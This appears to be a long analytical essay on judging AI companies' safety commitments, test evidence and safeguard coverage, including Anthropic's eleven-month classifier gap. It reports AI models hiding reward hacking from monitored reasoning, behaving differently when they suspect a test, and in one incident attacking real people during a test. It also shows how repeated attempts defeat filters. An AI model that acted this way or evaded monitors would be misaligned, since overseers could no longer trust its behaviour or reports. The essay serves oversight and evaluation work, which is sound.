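| A duty with a benchmark | Filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" (Anthropic) | Only with test results for the old and new filters |
| A duty with an undefined standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" (OpenAI, in METR's survey) | Not until OpenAI defines "sufficiently" |
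| A duty to try | "a significant effort to meet or exceed" a competitor's safeguard (Anthropic) | Only if the company plainly did nothing |
| A permission | "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" (xAI, in Stelling and colleagues) | No, because doing nothing complies |
| No commitment | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Anthropic, on its recommendations for the industry) | There is nothing to break |

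The first four all rest on a firm "will" or "require" in the original, which is why the verb alone is not enough.

Some clauses are weaker than they sound because their triggers depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a similar model, Meta's would not be unique, and the duty might never apply. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. A reader marking a trigger can check whether other companies' behaviour could stop it from applying.

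### A trigger that a company has reached

Anthropic has provided a rare case in which readers can see what a clause requires once its trigger is met. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at least twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and progress looks likely to speed up further.

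On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The results for the six parts of the clause are as follows.

The trigger is present and unusually detailed, but it still left room for dispute. A number in a trigger helps only if people can agree on how to measure it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the required doubling, although most of the relevant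 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It also plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It will publish risk reports on its progress, subject to outside review.

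The standard is mostly vague. For instance, the policy sets no pass mark for the tests of dangerous tendencies, though the comparison with bug bounties gives the internal testers a benchmark to exceed.

The policy's table of plans contains no deadlines. Anthropic keeps those in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a target date of 1 January 2027 for the jailbreak goal, which the company declared complete on 6 October 2026 after comparing an automated testing system with bug bounties it had run since April. The goal was well written because it had a date and a standard. But the policy describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", so a "we will" in the table can refer to something Anthropic elsewhere calls a goal.

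The framework specifies that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from other companies' AI.

Crossing the threshold has weak consequences for Anthropic. The company must get an outside review if its next risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition would be met if a careless competitor were close behind, and Anthropic concedes that it will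 often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

So the policy gives Anthropic much specific work to do and report on, but does not require it to bring the risk below any stated level before continuing. A reader could conclude that Anthropic has committed to the logging, with the reservation about roadmap goals, but not to a pause.

### Whether unsettled science excuses vague promises

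One could object that companies are right to keep their options open, because nobody knows yet which tests or safeguards will work on future models. A company that binds itself to the wrong ones may waste effort or make things worse. Anthropic, for example, once required a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities in tests, and found that such specific methods could become outdated. Testing every three months also pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

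Karnofsky's *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) is a personal defence of Anthropic's new policy. He acknowledges that the move away from hard commitments will upset some people, and points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise those commitments. Stelling and colleagues cite him for the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, presumably because a company that must stop if it finds a danger has a reason not to find it. They also note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is concerned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

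Outsiders cannot tell good judgement from neglect when a company promises only to apply safeguards "as appropriate". One company might have its experts study a danger for months and conclude that no new safeguard is needed, while another never looks. Both have kept the promise, and both leave the same public record. People also make plans around these documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle, and that by adopting the policy Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

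The objection is strongest for one of the six parts, the standard. Setting a sensible limit on how often a filter may fail requires science that is still developing, but a company can name a decider, a date or a consequence without it. The scores fit this distinction fairly well. A company that copied every peer's best practice would score only 28% on analysing risks but 75% on governance, where the median is just 20%. Similarly, companies write more precisely about protecting their models from theft, where they can borrow from ordinary computer security, than about preventing misuse. However, many of the best marks went to companies outside the leading five, which may find it easy to make promises that nobody is pressing them to carry out.

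A company can also keep its discretion while leaving a record of how it used it. Under Anthropic's policy, when a risk report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can still change its practice, but never reporting a significant change would be a breach. A clause that contains "as appropriate" can be classed as vague but accountable if there is a similar duty nearby, with a named person who must give reasons by a certain date. Without such a duty, the safeguard can be treated as optional.

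Discretion can also work in favour of safety. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic states in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. But outside the two scenarios about competitors, the policy would not oblige the company to pause again, or to continue this pause until its safeguards reached a particular standard.

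## Judging the evidence that a safeguard works

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still run a filter that stops very little. A reader needs test results or a record from real use to tell whether the filter works. System cards contain plenty of test results, but many of the tests don't involve a safeguard.

### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures whether the model can do something harmful. Testers might ask it questions about virology or have it attack a practice network, then compare its score with a skilled person's. If the model does badly, the company can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, and the verdict may be "ruled out". A "mitigated" verdict requires a safeguard test, which measures whether something stops the model from giving harmful help that it is able to give. Testers send harmful requests to the protected model and count the useful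 answers.

It can be hard to tell which kind of test a number came from. Suppose a card reports that a model scored 20% on a set of dangerous chemistry questions. The model may not have known the answers, or it may have known many of them and refused to give them. If it refused, anyone who got past the safeguards could get those answers. The card has to make clear whether the company left the safeguards on during the test.

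Capability tests and safeguard tests both tend to underestimate risk. A capability test shows the least that a model can do, because better prompts or more time might have got more out of it. A safeguard test shows the least harm that attackers could do, because they may find weaknesses that the testers missed.

### Results with and without the safeguard

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies should publish results for the model both with and without its safeguards. If a card shows only that the protected model refuses harmful requests, readers can't tell how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole it. If it shows only that the unprotected model is dangerous, they can't tell whether the safeguards are good enough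 for the company to offer the model to customers. The paper discusses four combinations of the two results, which fit the verdicts used here fairly well.

| Unprotected model | Protected model | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses reliably | Ruled out, and even a thief would gain little |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | Ruled out for now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
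| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | The safeguard works, as long as people can reach the model only through the company's service |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Partly mitigated at best, and the company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

This scheme pairs a capability score with a refusal rate, which is enough to show whether there is a danger and whether the safeguards hold. Measuring how much a safeguard achieves requires a stricter test that gives the same harmful requests to the model with and without the safeguard.

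A company may also have no earlier version of its model "without safeguards" to test. If it trained the model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, it may have to make an unprotected version for the test.

Bowen and colleagues say the version made for testing should comply with every request it is able to answer, but it may not. Meta published cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails", yet those models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without reporting how often it refused. If the test version refuses a third of harmful requests, the company will underestimate the danger.

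FAR.AI compared company reports in early 2025. OpenAI's card for o1 gave detailed results for both the low-refusal and protected versions of the model. Anthropic reported only on the low-refusal versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, stating that it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3. Companies have since changed their reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on dangerous capabilities, on the coverage of its safeguards and on how well they resist attack. Readers should check the current card before repeating any of the 2025 findings.

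A small experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single test result can hide. The researchers gave four models chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would not have shown this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they scored only 55% and 45% on the chemistry, so a refusal test alone would have made them look no safer than o1. The researchers had no access to unprotected models and had to use questions mild enough not to set off the safeguards. They present the experiment as an illustration, not a formal safety evaluation.

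### What makes a test informative

For any safeguard test, a reader can look for answers to these questions:

1. Which version of the model and the safeguard did the company test, and do customers get the same one?
2. How skilled were the testers, how long did they have, and did they know how the safeguard works?
3. What result would have counted as a failure, and did the company decide that before it saw the results?
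4. What is the comparison? For a safeguard it should be the same requests without the safeguard, and for a capability test it is usually human experts.
5. How many harmful requests got through, and out of how many?
6. How far could the result be off by chance?

How hard the testers try can matter more than anything else on the list. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that one AI monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% when researchers prepared the attacks better. If a card gives a low failure rate without describing the testers, the rate could come from either kind of test.

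The version tested matters partly because companies use models internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version can't detect problems that arose earlier in development. Results also go out of date when a company retrains the model or changes the filter.

### How much companies disclose about their tests

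*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns questions like these into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed of the time. All three came out before STREAM. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

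Taken together, the reports did better. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion at least partially, and for 8 of those, at least one satisfied it fully. No report satisfied any of the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing fully how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a reader, because a company that never says which results would count against it can describe almost any result as reassuring. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating.

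One of the paper's cases shows how missing details about a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. In that version, the models had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first version may have been too easy to separate them.

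Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and his co-authors added scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. A reader of Google's chart would have seen a modest improvement over the last model, but no sign that the new one could match specialists.

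STREAM covers question-and-answer tests of what a model knows or can do, but not red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The counts therefore show how well three companies documented their evidence on capability, and give little direct information about their safeguard tests. The assessors also helped write the standard they were applying, although they invited each company to dispute the results.

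Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked at the conditions behind the tests. They read 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine features. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the testers evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the access and resources the testers had (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers matters such as who chose and paid them. Of the 20 reports:

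- 12 described the testers' expertise, but only 3 their background
- 7 specified the testers' resources, such as their time, computing power or level of access to the model
- 3 disclosed how the company selected testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and mostly for the people who supplied human comparison scores
- none stated what would make the results obsolete

These scores measure disclosure, so a report that discloses it had no independent review can get full marks for that feature. Still, in 13 of the 20 reports, a reader could not tell whether a good result came from a week of expert effort or an afternoon of it.

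General transparency scores are even less useful for judging whether a safeguard works. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses AI models to grade documentation as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". Its section on risk mitigation is worth 4 points out of 100, compared with 20 for describing critical risks. Other sections give credit for reporting tests of a model's resistance to attack, but a detailed account would earn the same points whether the model passed or failed.

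### A worked example: from 60 in 100 to 3 in 100

Suppose a company sends 100 harmful requests to its model without a filter and gets 60 useful answers. With the filter on, it gets 3. These numbers are invented. The reduction is:

60% − 3% = 57 percentage points, or 57 ÷ 60 = 95% of the harmful answers

A different 100 requests would have given slightly different results. The usual rough measure of this is the standard error:

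√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

About two standard errors either side gives a 95% range of 47 to 67 points. The filter plainly does something.

How much gets through is less certain. A standard method for small samples (the Wilson interval) puts the true failure rate between about 1% and 8.5%, so it could be nearly three times the reported 3%. If the company had set a pass mark of 5% in advance, the filter would have passed on the reported rate, but the test would not have shown that the true rate is below 5%. With 15 failures in 500 requests, also 3%, the range would be about 1.8% to 4.9%, with its upper end just under the pass mark. Even after no failures in 100 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

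The evidence above concerns single requests, but a determined attacker will make more than one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Attempts | True failure rate 1% | True failure rate 3% | True failure rate 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 99% |
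| 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

So a filter that removes 95% of harmful answers still leaves someone who tries 100 times with a 95% chance of getting one. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and they may not be. The three failures might come from three unusual requests that always get a harmful answer, while the others never do. Or attackers might learn from each refusal and succeed more often than the table suggests.

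Whether this matters depends on the harm. The harm from mass-produced scam emails depends on their total volume, so a 95% cut prevents about 95% of it. For a project that needs ten useful answers, an attacker would need about 17 attempts without the filter and 333 with it. The extra attempts are a real obstacle if the company notices people who keep trying. If it bans an account after five blocked requests and the user can't return, the chance of getting even one useful answer falls to about 14%. A card that reports a failure rate per request should also explain what happens to users who persist.

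### When the indicator improves and the risk does not

Even a large and precise improvement can mislead if the company measures the wrong thing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which alone would make the penalty look like a successful safeguard, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

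Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes another figure from Google's full report, a 26% rise in signs of shortcut-taking in the model's solutions. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is much larger than that fall, presumably because it counts hacking-related words, and the model may have written less about each shortcut.

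Google found no such fall in a comparable run after it had hidden the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and no production model came out of it, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The same problem can arise with ordinary statistics. If a company bans half as many accounts for fraud as it did last quarter, there may be less fraud, or the company may have got worse at finding it. For any indicator, the reader should ask whether the safeguard could have changed the number without changing the harm. If it could, the reader should look for a second measure that is closer to the harm, as Google had when it examined the model's solutions as well as its words. This is becoming more important for safeguards that rely on monitoring models. The UK AI Security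 Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently than it would in real use when it detects signs that it is being tested. It might refuse a request it would otherwise answer, or score lower on a capability test than it could. This weakens evidence about the model's own behavior more than evidence about a separate filter, which blocks or passes requests whether or not the model detects those signs.

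In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. To get this figure, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and counted the cases in which a suspicion of being tested appeared to shape a real choice. But the card gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to discount the results.

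Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and that in 43% of tests it suspects it is being tested, which prevents all misbehaviour. Every failure then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%, which is only somewhat worse than 1%. But suspicion may be most common in the scenarios most likely to provoke misbehaviour, and then the tests could miss nearly all of the behaviour that matters. A company can address this by comparing how the model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, in otherwise similar situations. Without that comparison, a clean record in behaviour tests is weak evidence, and supports "partly mitigated" at most.

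A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an Anthropic model, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real. A company that dismisses a failure because "the model knew it was a test" therefore needs evidence for that claim.

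## Checking that a safeguard is switched on wherever the risk arises

Test results only show how well a safeguard works when it is running. To judge the risk, a reader also needs to know its coverage, meaning how much of the model's use it applies to. A filter that stops 97% of harmful requests in a test stops none in a product where the company hasn't installed it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its most important safeguards had been off for eleven months on platforms that its previous risk report had not considered.

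### What coverage does to the arithmetic

The formula for residual risk multiplied coverage by effectiveness. If a safeguard works by spotting misuse, its effectiveness has two parts, because the company has to detect the misuse and then do something useful about it, such as blocking the answer or banning the account. So, roughly:

protection = coverage × detection rate × chance of an effective response

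As an invented example, suppose a company's filter runs on 90% of use and detects 95% of the harmful requests there, and the company's response works 80% of the time. A system card would probably lead with the 95%, but overall protection is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%, so nearly a third of the harm gets through.

| Change | Protection |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Raise detection from 95% to 99% | 71% |
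| Raise coverage from 90% to 100% | 76% |
| Raise effective responses from 80% to 100% | 86% |

A better filter is worth the least here, although it is the improvement that a company can most easily show in a test.

The coverage figure in the formula should be the share of misuse the safeguard covers, but companies are more likely to know the share of traffic it covers. Suppose the filter runs on 99.9% of conversations, but half of all misuse happens in the other 0.1%, perhaps because attackers looked for places where the filter was off. Coverage of misuse is then 50%, and protection falls to 38%, though the company could still truthfully report 99.9% coverage.

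Companies usually run several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and a later review of the logs catches 90% of the rest, only 1% escape both. But suppose a single setting controls both safeguards, and someone has wrongly turned them off for 1% of use. Every harmful request in that 1% escapes, so the overall share that escapes is 0.99 × 1% + 1% × 100%, or about 2%. That is roughly double the original rate, even if attackers never notice the mistake.

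### Why a monitor on everything is not enough

The obvious remedy is to monitor every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does something close to this. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

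On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. That rate sounds low, but it applies to an enormous number of harmless conversations. Suppose that the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in every million. Self-assessment finds 780 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which makes 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. The rarer the misuse, the worse this gets:

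| Harmful conversations per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

If the company's reviewers only have time to read 1,000 of the 10,770 flags in the middle row and pick them at random, they will find about 72 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Coverage is 100% and detection is 78%, but protection is only about 7% because the reviewers can't read most of the flags. This is presumably why the assessment includes a priority score. If the score is accurate, reviewers who start with the highest-priority flags will find much more than 7% of the harmful conversations.

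The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, rather than the share of harmful conversations that the method catches. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful conversations the stronger classifier recognises 800, and self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. It might catch all of the remaining 200 or none of them, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Some of the "false alarms" may also be real misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. When a card gives a detection rate, it's worth checking whether the company compared its monitor with another AI, with human judgement or with harmful requests it had planted itself.

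### Questions about coverage

For any safeguard, a reader can look for answers to these questions:

1. Which products does it cover, including other companies' products that use the model?
2. Which customers does it cover, and can they turn it off?
3. Does it cover staff, contractors and outside testers?
4. Does it cover models that only the company uses, and special versions made for testing?
5. Who is exempt, who approved the exemption, and what protects against misuse by those people instead?
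6. How would the company notice if the safeguard stopped running?

A company can have good reasons to exempt some users or tests from a safeguard. Vaccine researchers may need answers that a biology filter would block, and a capability test has to be run on a model without its safeguards. Anthropic describes running models without their cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. An exemption is reasonable if the company knows who has it and has put some other control in place.

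The sixth question is the one I expect most companies to answer badly in their documents, and a good answer to it makes the others more believable. A company could send known harmful requests through every product on a schedule and raise an alarm if a model answers one. It could also compare the number of conversations its models handled with the number the filter scanned. If the models handled 10 million in a week and the filter scanned 9.9 million, the company needs to explain the other 100,000, even if nobody has complained. Bug bounties are no substitute for these checks, because participants usually attack the filter where it is running.

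Qualifying words matter in coverage claims. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its leading models as agents, so the coverage exists but is partial. It is also "building controls" to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which means those controls were not yet finished. The same post's statement that "our generally released models ship with safeguards" applies only to released models. All three statements are candid, but a hurried reader could conclude that the safeguards were on everywhere.

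### Eleven months without the classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic gets much of this feedback through outside vendors. It also runs classifiers meant to block answers that would help someone build a biological weapon, and released its first models with this protection in May 2025. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not check anything that went through its human-feedback platforms.

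Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' chats with its models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers it worries about.

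The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. The raw transcripts survived, but nothing prompted anyone to read them. This shared setting, like the one in the invented example above, helps explain how the gap could last so long.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had written during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

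- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises
- 62 came from neither

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

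That is fairly reassuring, with some limits. The review has the same yardstick problem as self-assessment, since staff read only what Claude Sonnet 5 had picked out, and the result depends on how much the model missed. The random sample was also small. Even if 30 transcripts out of 378 contain nothing concerning, about 35 in the whole set still could (at 95% confidence). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also disputes that short conversations are safe, arguing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker might be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single exchange could help substantially.

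Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk "very low but not negligible", and now judges that it was low at the time, which is one step higher. The review had found little sign of harm, so the change seems to reflect more what the gap implied about the rest of the system. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

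A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had gained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and Mowshowitz notes that it was able to check the logs for misuse. But Anthropic found out only because an outsider told it, which is a poor answer to the sixth question.

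### Whether a careful reader could have seen the gap

By then, Anthropic had published a good deal about these safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 let it give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, offered equivalent assurance. In a general description of its safeguards, Anthropic explained that it uses classifiers to detect violations in real time after deploying a model.

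Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, went further. The company described it as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally. The gap was open when Anthropic published the report. The table compares the two reports.

| Question | February report | What Anthropic disclosed in August |
|---|---|---|
| What does the assessment cover? | All of the company's activities and models | The February assessment had not considered the human-feedback platforms |
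| Who is exempt from the classifiers? | Users with exemptions, whom Anthropic vets manually | About 50,000 more people, whom outside vendors had vetted |
| What else would catch misuse? | Offline monitoring, among other measures | The setting that stopped the blocking also stopped the logging |
| How does the company check the classifiers? | Bug bounties, other red teaming and searches for jailbreaks | The classifiers had been off on these platforms for eleven months |

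A careful reader of these documents could have noticed that Anthropic had not shown full coverage, but could not have discovered the gap itself, because Anthropic didn't know about it. The February summary mentions exemptions without giving the number of people who had them. Its checks mostly test whether someone can beat the classifiers, which doesn't show whether the classifiers are running everywhere they are needed. The phrase "activities as a whole" describes what Anthropic intended to assess, which is weaker than evidence that it had looked at every place where people could use its models.

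So in February the answer to the fourth of the five questions, whether the safeguard is in force wherever the risk arises, was not a clear yes. That alone kept the verdict at "partly mitigated", however good the test results were. The objection would have looked pedantic at the time, and a reader who raised it about every company would also have raised many doubts that turned out to be groundless or that nobody has resolved.

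### A failure of assurance and an honest disclosure

The February risk report was too optimistic because it mistakenly left out 50,000 people. The classifiers that were missing are central to Anthropic's case that it can safely offer models with advanced knowledge of biology. Comparing the number of conversations on each platform with the number the classifiers scanned would probably have exposed the gap within days. Mowshowitz is more troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect than by the mistake itself.

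He is also grateful for the report. He thinks Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, and he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, so his opinion of the company improved moderately. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that it discloses failures like this partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A rival whose documents describe no such failure may have better controls, or it may never have checked, so readers who mark companies down only for disclosed failures will end up favoring companies that don't disclose them.

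The disclosure was not especially prominent. Mowshowitz locates it in section 4.5.8.2.2 of a 186-page report, and most press coverage led with a separate change to the company's misalignment rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls the revision of the February rating "quiet". Anyone checking where a safeguard applies should search a document of that length for words like "exempt", "exclude" and "internal use" as well as reading the summary.

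I think both readings are right. The failure matters more for the verdict on the biological risk, because a large group of people had access without the safeguard for eleven months. The disclosure matters more for how far to trust Anthropic in future. It is good evidence that the company will publish embarrassing findings about itself, though it can't show that the company has found everything. Since Anthropic thinks similar gaps are now more likely, closing this one in April doesn't justify raising the verdict to "mitigated on the evidence shown". To justify that, the company would have to show how it checks that the classifiers are running on every platform.

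## Spotting risks described as possible that have already occurred

Anthropic's February risk report was too optimistic about the bioweapon classifiers because nobody at the company had noticed the gap. Readers face a different problem when a company knows that something has already happened but warns only that it "could" happen. The warning is literally true, since the event could happen again, but most people will take it to mean that it hasn't happened yet. Anyone can check for this with a search engine. American judges have disagreed for years about when such warnings mislead investors.

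### How to run the test

1. Underline every "may", "could" and "might" in the passage on the risk. Skip any that only give permission, such as "customers may cancel".
2. Split each underlined sentence into the event and its consequences.
3. Search for the same event before the document's date. Try the company's incident reports and system cards, the news and public incident databases.
4. For each match, note when the event happened, when the company learned of it and when it told the public.
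5. Search the whole document, and any later amendments, for the incident before concluding that the company left it out.

A warning can present a past event as only possible by joining it to a consequence that is still uncertain. Suppose a company warns that "an intruder could read our customers' messages, which could harm our reputation." If an intruder read the messages last March and nobody outside the company knows, the first "could" describes something that has already happened. The company can still defend the whole sentence by pointing to the reputational harm, which remains a forecast.

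The dates in the fourth step help show whether a company concealed an event or didn't know about it. A company can't disclose an event it hasn't discovered, although a long delay in discovering it suggests that the company's monitoring is weak.

Database entries are leads to follow up, and some don't record an event. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), for example, is an entry with an AI-generated summary of a company document.

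If a model has already caused the harm, the company can't claim to have ruled the risk out. The verdict "mitigated on the evidence shown" then requires evidence from after the company fixed whatever went wrong.

### What American courts make of "could"

The best-known rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In March 2018, Google discovered that a software bug had exposed private profile data on its social network, Google+, to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the bug and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which warned about such security failures, had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a warning that something could happen may mislead people if it has already happened. Alphabet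 later settled for $350 million.

The court went further in 2023, in a case against Facebook. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that people could gain improper access to its users' data. It already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data, but it argued in court that the misuse had not hurt its business when it filed the report. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't matter, because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

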